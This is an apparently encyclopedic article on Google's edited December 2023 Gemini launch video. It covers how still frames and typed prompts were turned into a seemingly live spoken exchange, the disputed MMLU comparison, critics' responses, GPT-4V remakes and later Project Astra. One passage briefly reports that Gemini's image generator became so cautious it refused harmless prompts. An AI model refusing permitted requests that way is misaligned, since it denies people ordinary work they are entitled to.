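# Google's Edited "Hands-on with Gemini" Launch Video and the Dispute over Its Honesty

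## What the video showed and how it was made

"Hands-on with Gemini: Interacting with multimodal AI" is a promotional video, about six minutes long, that Google published on YouTube on 6 December 2023, the day it launched its Gemini family of AI models. A pair of hands draws pictures, holds up objects and plays small games on a table. A person talks, and a synthetic voice, apparently Gemini watching the table, answers almost at once. Google actually gave the model still images and typed prompts, and produced the spoken conversation afterwards. Google said the answers were genuine, and critics and defenders disagreed about how much that excused the video's presentation.

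OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its own products. Google's research lay behind some of that technology, but the company spent 2023 trying to catch up, first with a chatbot called Bard and then with Gemini. *Introducing Gemini*, the launch post by Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, announced three sizes of the model: Ultra, the largest; Pro, the mid-sized one; and Nano, which could run on a phone. The public could use Pro at once, inside Bard. Ultra would follow "early next year", after more safety checks, so until then people had to judge it from what Google chose to show. Ultra had beaten the best earlier results on 30 of 32 common academic tests, though Parmy Olson, a columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, pointed out that it led OpenAI's GPT-4 by only a few percentage points on most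 of the tests in Google's comparison. CNBC's *Google faces controversy over edited Gemini AI demo video* (2023) cited a report in The Information that Google had also replaced a set of in-person launch events with a virtual one.

Gemini is a multimodal model, meaning it accepts more than one kind of input, such as text and images. A prompt is the text, images or both that a person gives a model to get a response. In few-shot prompting, the prompt includes solved examples so that the model can follow their pattern. Latency is the delay between the prompt and the response. Most of what outsiders know about the prompts behind the video comes from the making-of post *How it's Made*, which Google put on its developer blog the same day. In it, creative director Alexander Chen (2023) went through a number of the prompts as a starter guide for developers.

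### The scenes

On launch day, a Boing Boing (2023) writer who took the video at face value described it step by step. A person says "Tell me what you see" and draws a squiggle on a sheet of paper, and Gemini's voice reports a squiggly line. As the person adds to the drawing, the voice calls it a bird and then, once there is water, a duck. The person brings out a blue rubber duck, and the voice says "What the quack!" When the person asks whether the toy will float, the voice says it is unsure of the material. The person squeezes the duck, it squeaks, and the voice concludes that it is rubber and will float.

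Next the person lays a world map on the table and asks for a game idea. The voice proposes "guess the country" and gives a clue about kangaroos and koalas, and the person points to Australia. The person then crumples the map into a ball, hides it under one of three cups and shuffles the cups, and Gemini picks the right one. When a hand makes the shapes of rock-paper-scissors, the voice names the game. It also recognises a butterfly and a dog in hand shapes and puts sketches of the sun and two planets in order. Olson singled out the moment when Gemini identifies a dot-to-dot picture as a crab before anyone has joined the dots.

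The layout strengthened the impression of a live session. Pixel Envy's *Google's Tricky Gemini Demo* describes a split screen, with the table on the left and Gemini's seemingly live interpretation on the right, while a human voice and a robotic one converse. Boing Boing's writer concluded that if the released product was this powerful, it would overtake ChatGPT.

### The production

Google first filmed the hands doing the activities, then gave the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts. The model replied in text. It received no spoken prompts or video. Google's spokesperson told Olson that the company had made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text".

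Ars Technica's *Google's best Gemini AI demo video was fabricated* (2023) reported that the researchers then picked the best interactions and cut them together with voice synthesis. Google's blurb for the video, which described "some of our favorite interactions", also implies a selection, but neither source gives the number of attempts Google discarded. The editors shortened the replies and removed waiting time, so each answer took longer than it appears to on screen. The user's spoken lines came from the typed text, and a spokesperson told the press that they were "all real excerpts from the actual prompts". The video used the model's replies but reconstructed the conversation around them, which made it close to what advertisers call a mock-up, a stand-in shown in place of the real product, material or process.

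Google did not name the model in the video. Olson and TechCrunch both thought it was probably Ultra. If they were right, viewers who tried the same tricks in Bard that day would have been using a smaller model.

### What the model received

Chen opens the making-of post with rock-paper-scissors, the scene where the video and the prompts are easiest to compare. About two minutes and forty-five seconds into the video, a hand silently makes a series of gestures and the voice answers unprompted.

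| What the viewer saw | What the model received | What it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a silent run of gestures, with no question | A still of an open hand, with the words "Tell me what you see" | An open right hand with the fingers spread |
| Part of the same silent run | A still of a fist | "A person knocking on a wooden door" |
| Part of the same silent run | A still of a hand with two fingers out | A common symbol for the number two |
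| The voice says: "I know what you're doing! You're playing Rock, Paper, Scissors!" | All three gestures together, with the words "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game." | "You're playing rock, paper, scissors." |

The misread fist matters less than the help Gemini received, since a person might also miss the game when shown a single frame with no movement or context. In the video, Gemini recognizes unaided that the gestures belong together and form a game, but in the exchange that Chen published, a human had already grouped the pictures and told the model that they showed a game. Gemini only had to identify which one. It did so correctly, and in a follow-up it identified that the player was alternating between rock and scissors and advised against the habit.

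Chen's post shows one method that worked, which was to give Gemini all three gestures at once, with the hint. Chen publishes no attempt without the hint, so readers can't tell whether Gemini needed it. TechCrunch went further than this evidence when it inferred from the post that the model "must" receive the gestures together and with the hint.

The voice's line in the video is also longer than the answer in the post, with "I know what you're doing!" added. Google told viewers only that it had shortened the outputs, which does not explain the extra words. Perhaps the line came from another run, or someone wrote it for the film. Chen promises only "some of the prompting approaches" behind the video, so the post is not a full transcript, and the mismatch does not prove that Google invented the line.

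With the planets the gap is a single clause. In the video the person sets out three sticky notes with doodles of the sun, Saturn and Earth and asks whether the order is correct. The typed prompt in the post continues: "Consider the distance from the sun and explain your reasoning." Gemini gave the right order, Sun, Earth, Saturn. But "correct order" could also mean order of size, and working out which order the person has in mind is part of what a viewer would admire. The typed prompt settled that in advance. (Google DeepMind's Oriol Vinyals later posted a different set-up for this question, without the clause about the sun but with an instruction to act as an expert on planets.)

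The cup game needed much more preparation. Chen's prompt numbered the cup positions 1, 2 and 3 and recorded the ball's starting position under cup 3 as "empty, empty, ball". It then gave two solved turns, pairing pictures of a swap between cups 2 and 3 with the new state, "empty, ball, empty", and pictures of a swap between cups 1 and 2 with "ball, empty, empty". The prompt ended with pictures of one more swap and a blank label. Gemini correctly filled in "1 and 3" and the state "empty, empty, ball", and when Chen asked, it recounted the whole sequence in a paragraph.

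This is few-shot prompting, and it changes the task. In the video, Gemini appears to track a hidden ball through a continuous shuffle. In the post, the model had to recognise from stills which two cups were changing places, then apply that swap to a line of text. It did not have to keep track of the ball's position between turns, because the prompt recorded it after every earlier turn. Chen also concedes that Gemini does not always get the game right.

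The map game differs from the film more than any other scene in the post. In the video, as quoted in BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, the person asks Gemini to "come up with a game idea", and Gemini seems to invent one. In the post, a human supplies the game. The prompt instructs the model to think of a country and give a clue that fits only that country, and explains that the user will answer by pointing at a map. It then gives a complete sample turn, with Greenland as the answer, one wrong guess (Canada) and one right one. After this example, Gemini wrote its own clue, about kangaroos and koalas, and correctly judged a hand pointing at Brazil as wrong and a hand pointing at Australia as right in two new pictures. Chen is open about this: "We've basically taught Gemini our game logic just by giving it an example."

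The BBC concluded that Gemini did not invent the game, and that is clearly true of the run in the post. But the published prompts do not include the spoken request for a game idea. If the user's lines were all excerpts from actual prompts, as the spokesperson said, then Google used at least one unpublished prompt for this scene, and nobody outside the company can tell how Gemini responded to it.

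Chen's account of a coin trick shows the same kind of steering. The exchange used four images and five typed prompts. Gemini first said the coin was in the right hand, then said it was gone, and said "the coin was palmed" only when Chen asked how it had disappeared.

The making-of post omits the duck scene, which opens the video and which nearly every report described. The BBC reported that the model received a still image of the rubber duck with a question about its material, then a text prompt explaining that the duck squeaks when squeezed. The squeak that appears to change Gemini's answer in the video therefore reached the model as text, not sound. The post also gives no prompts for the drawing that turns from a squiggle into a duck, and TechCrunch's reporter began to doubt that the exchange had taken place. Missing documentation is weak evidence of fabrication, particularly since the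 post covers only a selection, but it makes the best-known scene the hardest to check.

### The notices and the making-of post

Google did tell viewers some of this. The advertising lawyer Gonzalo Mon (2024), in *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry*, records that a notice at the start of the video read "Sequences shortened throughout." The opening on-screen text also said that Google had been capturing footage to test Gemini, "showing it a series of images" and having it reason about them. The YouTube description said that "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity" and linked to the making-of post. Viewers had to click "more" to see either, and CNBC noted that the sentence about latency did not appear in the video itself.

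The wording about shortening and latency describes edits to something that took place. A reader could reasonably picture a real spoken session with the pauses trimmed, as Pixel Envy's writer did after reading the description. The phrase "a series of images" comes closest to disclosing the use of still images, but it is easy to miss because video follows it on screen. Neither the opening text nor the notices mention that the prompts were typed rather than spoken.

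The making-of post is dated 6 December, the same day as the video, and the BBC and Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* both report that Google released the two together. The post was therefore not a response to criticism, and anyone who followed the link on the first day could have read the prompts for the cups and the map game.

Chen never states in the post that the spoken conversation did not take place. She writes that the inputs were "image and text in this case", and mentions "a few still frames" in the passage on a charades game, but she does not mention voice or say how long the replies took. A careful reader who remembered the video could infer that the conversation was staged. In 2024, the National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, which BBB National Programs runs, closed an inquiry into the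 video after Google agreed to show it only together with the post.

### The first three days

Sundar Pichai shared the video on X on Wednesday 6 December, writing that the best way to understand Gemini's capabilities was "to see them in action". It had about a million views within a day. Olson's column, out by Thursday, included the spokesperson's statement about still frames and text. Olson added, in blunter words than the spokesperson's, that the demo "wasn't carried out in real time or in voice". This followed from what the spokesperson said, but later reports tended to treat all of it as Google's admission.

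TechCrunch and the BBC credited Bloomberg with the first report, while CNBC wrote that The Information had already pointed out the method. The making-of post had already shown the images and typed prompts since Wednesday. Bloomberg's column added confirmation from Google that a general reader could understand without comparing prompts.

TechCrunch followed with its own report on Thursday, and Vinyals defended the video on X the same day. On Friday 8 December, Ars Technica and CNBC published their reports, and Google gave CNBC a new description of the video as "an illustrative depiction of the possibilities of interacting with Gemini". BGR remarked that the video's YouTube page still did not include what Google had told Bloomberg.

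Investors at first paid more attention to the launch. Bloomberg's *Alphabet Rallies as Gemini Release Eases Fears Over AI Position* (2023) reported that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 5.3 per cent on Thursday, their biggest one-day gain since July, adding more than $87 billion to its market value. The shares were trading lower on Friday. Lahiri (2023), in *What's Going On With Google Parent Alphabet Stock Friday?*, attributed the fall to the reports about the video but did not say how large it was. That explanation is doubtful because the first of those reports had appeared by Thursday, when the shares rose.

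## Google's defence and the critics' charge

Google defended the video in a few short statements between 7 and 11 December. The fullest was a post on X by Vinyals, who co-led the Gemini project. Vinyals wrote that the prompts and outputs were all genuine, though "shortened for brevity", according to The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023). Vinyals added that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like", and that Google had made it "to inspire developers". A spokesperson gave the BBC much the same account. According to BGR, Google referred The Verge to Vinyals's post, which makes the post the closest thing to an official reply.

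### Google's case

Google's best point is that the model's answers were genuine. No critic found evidence that the company had scripted both halves of the conversation, apart from a few unexplained words in the rock-paper-scissors scene. Devin Coldewey, who wrote the TechCrunch report and called the video fake, accepted that Gemini appeared to have generated the responses.

Vinyals's phrase "could look like" adds a second argument. Gemini was a model for other companies to build on, and a developer who wanted a talking assistant could add speech recognition for input and a synthetic voice for output. On this view, the video was a sketch of such a product, aimed at people who knew that the model would be only one part of it. Using stills is also less of a cheat than it sounds, because Gemini takes in video as a sequence of frames, according to the Gemini Team's launch report, *Gemini: A Family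 of Highly Capable Multimodal Models* (2023).

Google also published prompts from the video on the day of its release, including one showing a fist, which Gemini mistook for someone knocking on a door. This suggests that Google was not trying to hide its method. Chen invited developers to try their own prompts in Google AI Studio, a free web tool, and Pichai and Hassabis had promised them access to Gemini Pro from 13 December, a week after the launch. The podcaster Robert Wiblin thought the video was impressive and not faked, though possibly cherry-picked.

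Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Google Assistant and Bard, went further than Vinyals. At a Fortune conference in San Francisco on 11 December, she called the video "completely real" (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). She said that the prompts and responses were real, and that Google had shortened parts and told viewers so in the video.

Her version is harder to defend than his, because a film of what an experience could look like is not a record of one that anyone had. Eli Collins, a vice president of products at Google DeepMind, had already told Bloomberg that the duck-drawing demonstration was still at the research stage and not part of Google's products, according to The Decoder. Of all the editing, critics objected least to the shortening that Hsiao mentioned.

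### Real outputs, unreal interactions

In TechCrunch, Coldewey argued that the video misled viewers about "the speed, accuracy, and fundamental mode of interaction". He did not object to cutting pauses or housekeeping commands. But using real outputs did not fix the problem, he said, because the video presented an exchange and the outputs were only half of it. His first example was the rock-paper-scissors scene, where in his view the grouped pictures and the hint made the real interaction different from the one on screen.

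The complaint is strongest on the mode of interaction, because the notices on the video did not disclose it. On speed, Google did say that it had reduced latency, though it never said by how much. On accuracy, Coldewey could only ask whether Gemini got the planets right at first or failed until someone added the clause about distance from the sun. Google could have answered by saying how many attempts it made, but it did not.

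Coldewey also objected to Google's wording. Reviewers use "hands-on" for an account of using a product, and a description promising "our favorite interactions" implies that those interactions took place. If viewers should have known better, he argued, then they should assume that Google exaggerates in all its AI demonstrations. A spokesperson asked him to take "faked" out of the headline. He had been unsure about the word himself, but he kept it. The word is more accurate for the conversation, which did not happen, than for the answers, which Gemini apparently produced.

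Vinyals's phrase "shortened for brevity" has a further problem that the defence never dealt with. Trimming an answer leaves the model's achievement roughly where it was. Trimming a prompt can change the task, because the prompt is where the help is. The planets question in the video is a real excerpt, as Google said, but without the clause about the sun it sounds harder than the one Gemini answered. (Vinyals's follow-up demonstration was partly a reply to this.)

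Grady Booch, a software engineer and IBM Fellow, replied to Vinyals, "Ah, the age-old art of deceptive demos". He wrote that Google should have made all this "abundantly clear". His reply to Chris Anderson, who runs the TED conferences, is more useful as evidence. Anderson had written that he could not stop thinking about the demo, and wondered whether within a year a Gemini 2.0 might sit in on a board meeting, follow the slides and the talk, and contribute intelligently. Booch told him that he had been deceived, in an exchange that Assembly reprinted from Ars Technica. Anderson was extrapolating from the live listening and watching in the demo, which Google had constructed.

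People closer to the field also misjudged it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, revised his post on the launch because he "did not fully appreciate how fake" the demonstration was. Developers on the forum Hacker News kept the video on the front page throughout Thursday, and one of them wrote, "I was fooled." Nobody surveyed viewers, but these individual reactions count against the idea that a technical audience would naturally see the video as a sketch.

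Some of Google's own staff objected too. According to The Decoder's summary of reports by Bloomberg and The Information, one employee said that the video gave an unrealistic picture of how easy it was to get impressive results from Gemini, and others passed around jokes and memes about the gap between the film and the system. The reports do not show how many employees shared this view, but the worked examples behind the cup game and the map game support the complaint about effort.

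### The middle view

Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, thought Google had spoiled a good product launch. His article in TheWrap, *Google's Gemini Marketing Trick*, begins, "Google really didn't have to exaggerate." Kantrowitz accepted that technology companies often exaggerate in demonstrations, and he called Gemini a stunning model that lived up to months of hype. But he thought this video felt different because it made Google look under strain. Malcolm Ethridge, an executive at the wealth management firm CIC Wealth, told him it was "a little bit shocking" that the pioneer of generative AI would "juice the results" to get ahead of Microsoft and OpenAI.

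Even Coldewey thought a small change would have prevented the row. He wrote in TechCrunch that nobody would have minded if the video had been introduced at the start as "a stylized representation of interactions our researchers tested", because people expect such films to be partly aspirational. That label would not have disclosed the typed prompts or the stills, but it would have stopped viewers from treating the film as a recording. Google used a very similar description, "illustrative depiction", when it spoke to CNBC, but did not give it to the video's audience.

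Some critics disputed that Gemini was impressive without the embellishment. Timothy B. Lee, in Understanding AI's *Google Gemini and the future of large language models*, called its performance mediocre. He had been eager to try the multimodal features, but then read in the release notes that Bard with Gemini Pro accepted only text for now. He rated Pro as roughly equal to GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older model, and, based on Google's own figures, considered Ultra only an incremental improvement on GPT-4. The BBC judged that Gemini, when working from still images and text, had much the same abilities as GPT-4. Olson noted that ChatGPT Plus could already reproduce many of the video's tricks, though she excluded the hidden ball and the unfinished crab.

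This weakens Kantrowitz's view that the exaggeration was needless. If Gemini and GPT-4 were about equal at describing pictures, then Gemini looked a generation ahead mostly because of the fluent, seemingly live conversation, which Google had put together afterwards.

### The MMLU comparison

The critics' second complaint was about a test score. MMLU, short for massive multitask language understanding, is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including mathematics, history, law and medicine. Its creators put human experts' performance at 89.8 per cent. Pichai and Hassabis announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0 per cent and was the first model to outperform those experts. Google compared this with 86.4 per cent for GPT-4.

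The two models were tested on the exam under different conditions. GPT-4's score was 5-shot, meaning its prompt included five solved questions. Gemini Ultra's was CoT@32, meaning the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, a method called chain of thought (CoT), and tried each question 32 times.

Google added a rule of its own to the second method. If enough of the 32 attempts agree, the majority answer counts. If they do not, the system ignores them and takes the single answer that the model rates most likely without written reasoning. The researchers chose the required level of agreement separately for each model, using a set of questions reserved for tuning. They called the procedure "uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought". (DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, in *Google’s Multimodal Challenger*, rightly called the comparison misleading but mistook the 32 attempts for 32 examples in the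 prompt.)

The technical report, *Gemini*, gives both models' scores under both methods, and an appendix adds two simpler ones.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% (previously reported) | GPT-4, by 2.7 points |
| CoT@32 with Google's rule | 90.04% | 87.29% (Google's own test) | Gemini Ultra, by 2.75 points |
| 32 chains of thought without the rule | 85.0% | 87.3% | GPT-4, by 2.3 points |
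| Most likely answer, no written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4, by 0.2 points |

The headline took Gemini's score from the second row and GPT-4's from the first, for a lead of about 3.6 points. With CoT@32 for both, Gemini still wins by 2.75 points, so the mismatch added less than a point. The more serious omission is the comparison with 5-shot for both, which GPT-4 wins by almost the same margin. GPT-4 also leads in the two comparisons from the appendix, so Gemini's lead depended on the fallback rule. Without that rule, 32 attempts at written reasoning raised Gemini's score by only one point.

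None of this makes the 90 per cent figure false. Trying a question many times is a legitimate way to use a model, and Google put GPT-4 through the same procedure. But chatbots in 2023 did not answer users' questions by making 32 attempts and taking a calibrated vote. Mowshowitz wondered when companies would build such methods into their products. He also remarked on how neatly 90.04 per cent cleared the human score of 89.8, and mentioned that creative prompting might take GPT-4 to 89.

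Google disclosed far more here than it did for the video. The main results table in *Gemini* gives all four scores from the first two rows with the method used for each, a footnote explains the rule, and the appendix states that Gemini benefits from it more than GPT-4 does. An attentive reader could redo the whole comparison from Google's numbers, as the critics did. Google's more prominent statements were less careful. The report's running text compares 90.04 per cent with a previous best of 86.4 without saying there that the methods differ, and a later revision, *Gemini* (2023), written after Google had renamed Bard, kept that wording. The launch post mentioned a "new benchmark approach" but not that GPT-4's figure came from another one. In 2024 Google's Gemini product page noted that earlier models' evaluations "use different prompting techniques", which is accurate but doesn't indicate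 that the ranking could reverse.

Some critics went too far. Joey Krug, whom Mowshowitz cites, said that Google had fudged its benchmarks across the board. The table in *Gemini* does not support that. On MATH, a mathematics test, and BIG-Bench-Hard, a test of difficult reasoning, Gemini and GPT-4 were given the same number of examples, and Gemini led by half a point or less. Google also reported that Gemini clearly lost on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by 87.8 per cent to 95.3, though it suggested that such scores depend heavily on what is in the training data. There is another mismatch on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. *Gemini* states that both models used the same prompting technique, but its table lists a majority vote over 32 attempts for Gemini and a 5-shot method for GPT-4.

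The Decoder saw the score and the video as part of the same effort to make Gemini look superior to GPT-4, when the two models were about equal. Mowshowitz treats the honesty of DeepMind's capability reports as an important sign of its commitment to safety, and these lapses troubled him more than anything in its safety precautions.

### The apology Google did not write

Google does not appear to have published a retrospective on the video or an apology for it. Eleven weeks after the launch, it did publish an explanation and apology for a different Gemini problem. The Gemini app had begun generating images of people in early February 2024, and some were historically inaccurate or offensive. On 23 February, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, said in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company was sorry the feature had not worked well. Raghavan said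 that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense, and that the model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless prompts. Google switched off images of people and promised extensive testing before their return.

Pichai was blunter in a note to employees, which Michigan Public (2024) quoted from NPR's reporting. He wrote, "We got it wrong," and promised structural changes, "improved launch processes" and more testing. Raghavan's post does not mention the December video.

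The difference is partly understandable. Google had to withdraw the image generator because it failed when people used it, whereas the video caused no such failure. Apologising for the video would have meant admitting that the company had shown poor judgement, while Raghavan could attribute the image generator's problems to how the model was tuned. Hsiao's phrase "completely real" also made it hard for Google to change its position.

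A self-critique modelled on Raghavan's post would have had to begin by stating, as Chen never did, that the spoken conversation did not take place. It would also have had to say that the notices about shortening and latency gave viewers no way of knowing this, and explain who had thought them sufficient. Google already had most of the other information it needed. It could have named the model, given the real response times and the number of discarded attempts, and published the full prompts for every scene, including the duck and the request for a game idea. It would have needed to put the 5-shot benchmark scores, 83.7 and 86.4 per cent, next to the headline figure. Just as Raghavan promised more testing, Google would have had to promise a rule for its next demonstration, such as an opening caption stating what input the model received and how long it took to reply.

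## Whether Gemini could do what the video showed

People who argued over whether Gemini could do what the video showed often meant different things. The weakest claim is that the model could recognise the pictures, and the evidence for this is good. A stronger claim is that it could work out what was going on without hints or solved examples, and the evidence for this is patchy. The most ambitious claim is that a person could talk to it live while it watched, and Google offered no evidence for this at the time.

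### Recognising the pictures

Few critics disputed that Gemini could do what the video showed. In the making-of post, Gemini describes a drawing as a guitar, drums, an amplifier and a palm tree. It also picks the more aerodynamic of two small racing cars and gives sensible reasons, its lower profile and more streamlined shape. Deseret News (2023) reported that Ars Technica thought the model's image recognition was "nothing to sneeze at" and roughly level with GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images.

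Outside researchers soon reached a similar view. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4V compete in visual capabilities* described two papers from Tencent Youtu Lab, the University of Hong Kong and other institutions, which compared Gemini Pro with GPT-4V on tasks such as recognising images and reading the text in them. They found the models about even, with a slight edge for GPT-4V. The video probably used Ultra rather than Pro. In *Gemini*, Google reported that Ultra scored 62.4 per cent on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, more than five points above the previous best. A model that can answer most of those questions can very probably identify a rubber duck, even if it sometimes mistakes a fist for someone knocking on a door.

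### Doing it without help

The best published evidence that Gemini could reason unaided is a game of charades. Chen gave it a few still frames of someone acting and typed "Guess what movie I'm acting out." Gemini answered "The Matrix". Chen then asked which part, telling it to look at the body movements, and Gemini named the scene where Neo dodges bullets. The prompt contained no solved example. The word "movie" was a hint, but a human charades partner would also expect to be guessing a film.

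A few days after the launch, Vinyals posted a recording of himself using Google's developer tool. The Decoder said it combined images and prompts similar to those in the video, though without live video or speech, and concluded that Pro and Ultra did have the underlying capabilities. The prompts were shorter than Chen's, but for the planets question Vinyals still told the model beforehand to act as an expert on planets. This gives away less than Chen's clause about distance from the sun, because an expert could also order planets by size. But it does reveal that the doodles relate to planets, which Gemini seems to recognize on its own in the video. The recording therefore shows that Gemini needed less help than the making-of post suggested, but not that it could answer without any.

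The case for unaided reasoning is weakest in the cup game. Chen wrote that a "fake out move", in which the player swaps two empty cups, sometimes seemed to trip Gemini up. All three swaps in the published run moved the ball, so a model that had only learned to change the ball's position at every turn could have got through it. A fake-out would test for this because the ball stays where it was. Chen did not publish an example of one, or say whether the errors came from misreading which cups had moved or from updating the ball's position wrongly.

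Fake-outs are also common. With three cups and one ball, one of the three possible swaps involves two empty cups, so someone who shuffles at random will make a fake-out about once every three swaps, and will get through five swaps without one only about 13 per cent of the time. Gemini also made its errors when it was given solved turns and a written record of the ball's position, and it appears to have neither in the video.

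Sean Endicott wrote in Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand* that Google had "trained Gemini how to play the game". "Trained" is imprecise, since solved examples in a prompt do not change the model. His complaint is still valid, because viewers thought they saw Gemini recognise a game from three cups on a table, when Google had explained the game first.

### Why the successes give no success rate

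According to Assembly, Google's researchers "edited together successful responses". If Gemini solved a task only one time in five and the team tried it ten times, the chance of at least one success would be about 89 per cent, and a film of that success would look the same as a film of a model that never failed. In general, if a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a model with almost any *p* above zero will produce a good clip if it gets enough attempts.

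To estimate *p*, an outsider needs to know how many attempts were made. Ideally, the researchers would also have chosen the tasks before seeing the results. The MMMU score provides this kind of information because it includes the 37.6 per cent of questions that Ultra missed. Google did not report the number of attempts for any scene in the video. The closest thing to a count is Chen's use of "sometimes" in describing the cup game.

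Google was also cautious about the best-known scene, the duck drawing that opens the video. Eli Collins told Bloomberg that it was still at the research stage and added, "This is V1." He may have meant that the feature did not work reliably, or only that nobody had yet built it into a product. He did not admit that Gemini failed to recognise the duck, but by Google's own account, customers could not use what the "hands-on" video showed in that scene.

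### The remake with GPT-4 Vision

Within a week of the launch, Greg Sadetsky, who makes technology videos under the name Greg Technology, had built a live version of the demonstration with OpenAI's model. GPT-4V took still images and text. It did not take in a video stream or hear a voice, so Sadetsky wrote a small browser program to do the rest, and put the code on GitHub. It worked like this:

1. The program took frames from the camera as still images.
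2. The browser's speech recognition turned Sadetsky's spoken question into text.
3. The program sent the images and the text to GPT-4V, which replied in text.
4. Speech software read the reply aloud.

Sadetsky filmed the result in one take, with his computer's clock in view. When he made a heart with his hands, GPT-4V first described it as binoculars and gave the right answer only when he asked again. It identified rock-paper-scissors on the first attempt but took longer to answer. He had asked what game he was playing, which gave the same help as Chen's hint. GPT-4V quickly recognised his drawing as a duck or a similar bird on water.

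The remake was visibly slower than Google's film. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-4V user remade Google's deceptive Gemini AI demo without editing cheats* mentioned a "pregnant gap" before each spoken reply, and Android Authority's *YouTuber uses GPT-4 Vision to do Google's Gemini demo actually in real-time* (2023) found it slower and less polished, but neither gave the length of the delay. The program also worked for a Tom's Guide reporter, who installed it on a laptop, where it correctly identified hand gestures, a glass coffee cup and a book, including the book's title and author (*YouTuber recreates 'faked' Google Gemini video*).

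A second remake, by Julien De Luca, shows what sort of hidden help a live product can use. According to Geeky Gadgets' *Real Google Gemini demo created*, De Luca captured frames at regular intervals and joined them into a single picture so that GPT-4V could follow movement. At first the model's answers referred to strips and grids, and De Luca had to rework its standing instructions heavily before it treated the picture as a video and read the frames in order. A developer can write such instructions once and use them whatever the user does. But a hint that the user is playing a game, or a set of solved cup swaps, works only if someone knows in advance what the user will do. Much of the help in Chen's prompts was of this second kind, so a developer could not simply have hidden it inside a general assistant.

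The remakes support Vinyals's point that a developer could build a live spoken conversation around a model that accepts only still images and text. They don't show that Gemini Ultra could have held one. Tom's Hardware claimed in its headline that ChatGPT "outperforms Gemini AI in real-time work", and Tom's Guide concluded that OpenAI was far ahead of its competitors, but neither had tested Gemini the same way. Ultra would probably have recognised Sadetsky's pictures, since the smaller Pro roughly matched GPT-4V. Its speed is much harder to guess, because larger models tend to respond more slowly and Google had cut the waiting time from the only video that might show Ultra at work. Sadetsky later added Gemini support to his program and made a video comparing Gemini Pro with GPT-4, but Pro's speed would not establish how fast Ultra was.

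His original remake also left out the hidden ball, the map game and the unfinished crab. It matched the easier scenes.

### From Project Astra to Gemini Live

Four months after the video's release, Gizmodo wrote in *Google's Gemini Demo* (2024) that what the video had shown was "still nowhere close to reality." This was a fair description of Google's products, though Sadetsky had already shown a rough version of the idea with a rival's model.

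Google answered in May 2024 at I/O, its annual developer conference, with a prototype called Project Astra. The user pointed a phone or a pair of glasses at things and asked about them aloud. Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* carried a label that the 2023 video lacked, stating that all the demonstrations were "taken in one continuous take, in real-time". A continuous take rules out trimmed pauses and a conversation added afterwards, but Google could still have filmed several takes and published the best, so the success rate remains unknown.

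Astra continuously encoded video frames, combined them with the user's speech in a timeline of events, and stored that information for quick recall. 9to5Google's *'Gemini Live' lets you talk to Gemini as Google demos 'Project Astra'* (2024) reported that it ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer model than those in the 2023 launch, and "other task specific models". Google DeepMind said that reducing the response time to a conversational level was "a difficult engineering challenge", a problem the editors of the 2023 video had handled by cutting out the waiting.

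Visitors to the conference could try Astra themselves. PhoneArena found it more impressive in person than in the recorded film, and described a camera pointed down at a table for a series of games, much as in the 2023 video. *I just played Pictionary with Google's Project Astra*, in Tom's Guide, said that Astra appeared to live up to the hype as a tool for looking at things and describing them.

The closest match to the duck scene comes from a Google employee. In *I tried 8 of our newest AI products and updates*, Gartenberg (2024) described a game of Pictionary in which Astra revised its guess live as someone drew. It would not guess from a circle alone, then saw a stick figure as the drawing grew, and answered Hamlet when the figure was holding up a skull emoji. Google had designed the games and supplied the toys that visitors could show to the camera, so these sessions are weak evidence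 of how Astra would have performed elsewhere, but they are much better evidence of live conversation than anything Google had offered in December.

At the same event Google announced Gemini Live, a spoken conversation mode for its Gemini app, and promised to let users turn on the camera later in 2024. The feature reached developers before it reached the app. Beebom's *Here's How You Can Try Google's Project Astra (Kind of)* explained how anyone with a Google account could talk to Gemini 2.0 for free in AI Studio using a webcam or phone camera, and said it really felt like a real-time conversation.

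The camera arrived in the app itself in early 2025. heise online's *Google Gemini Live* reported that owners of the Pixel 9 and Samsung's Galaxy S25 could use it and speak to it in 45 languages. It did not do everything Google had demonstrated; PhoneArena's *Google's Gemini update that can tell you live what it sees* pointed out that Astra had also remembered objects its camera had seen moments earlier. According to BGR's *6 New Project Astra Features Google Announced At I/O 2025* (2025), Google made the camera free for all Android and iPhone users at I/O in May 2025, nearly a year and a half after the video.

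By late 2026, live camera conversation was an ordinary feature that Google kept updating. In August the company moved Gemini Live to Gemini 3.5 Live, a model that TechRadar's *Gemini Live just got a major upgrade* described as better at handling interruptions and processing live visuals. In September, Ouyang and Jaganathan (2026) announced its successors for Google in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*, and Li (2026) reported in *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep* that the app was already using one of them. Users now had more everyday concerns, such as what happens to the footage. Schenck (2026) noted in *Google could be working on an incognito upgrade for Gemini Live* that Google normally saves video shared with Gemini Live in the user's activity record, and found signs of a mode that might not keep it.

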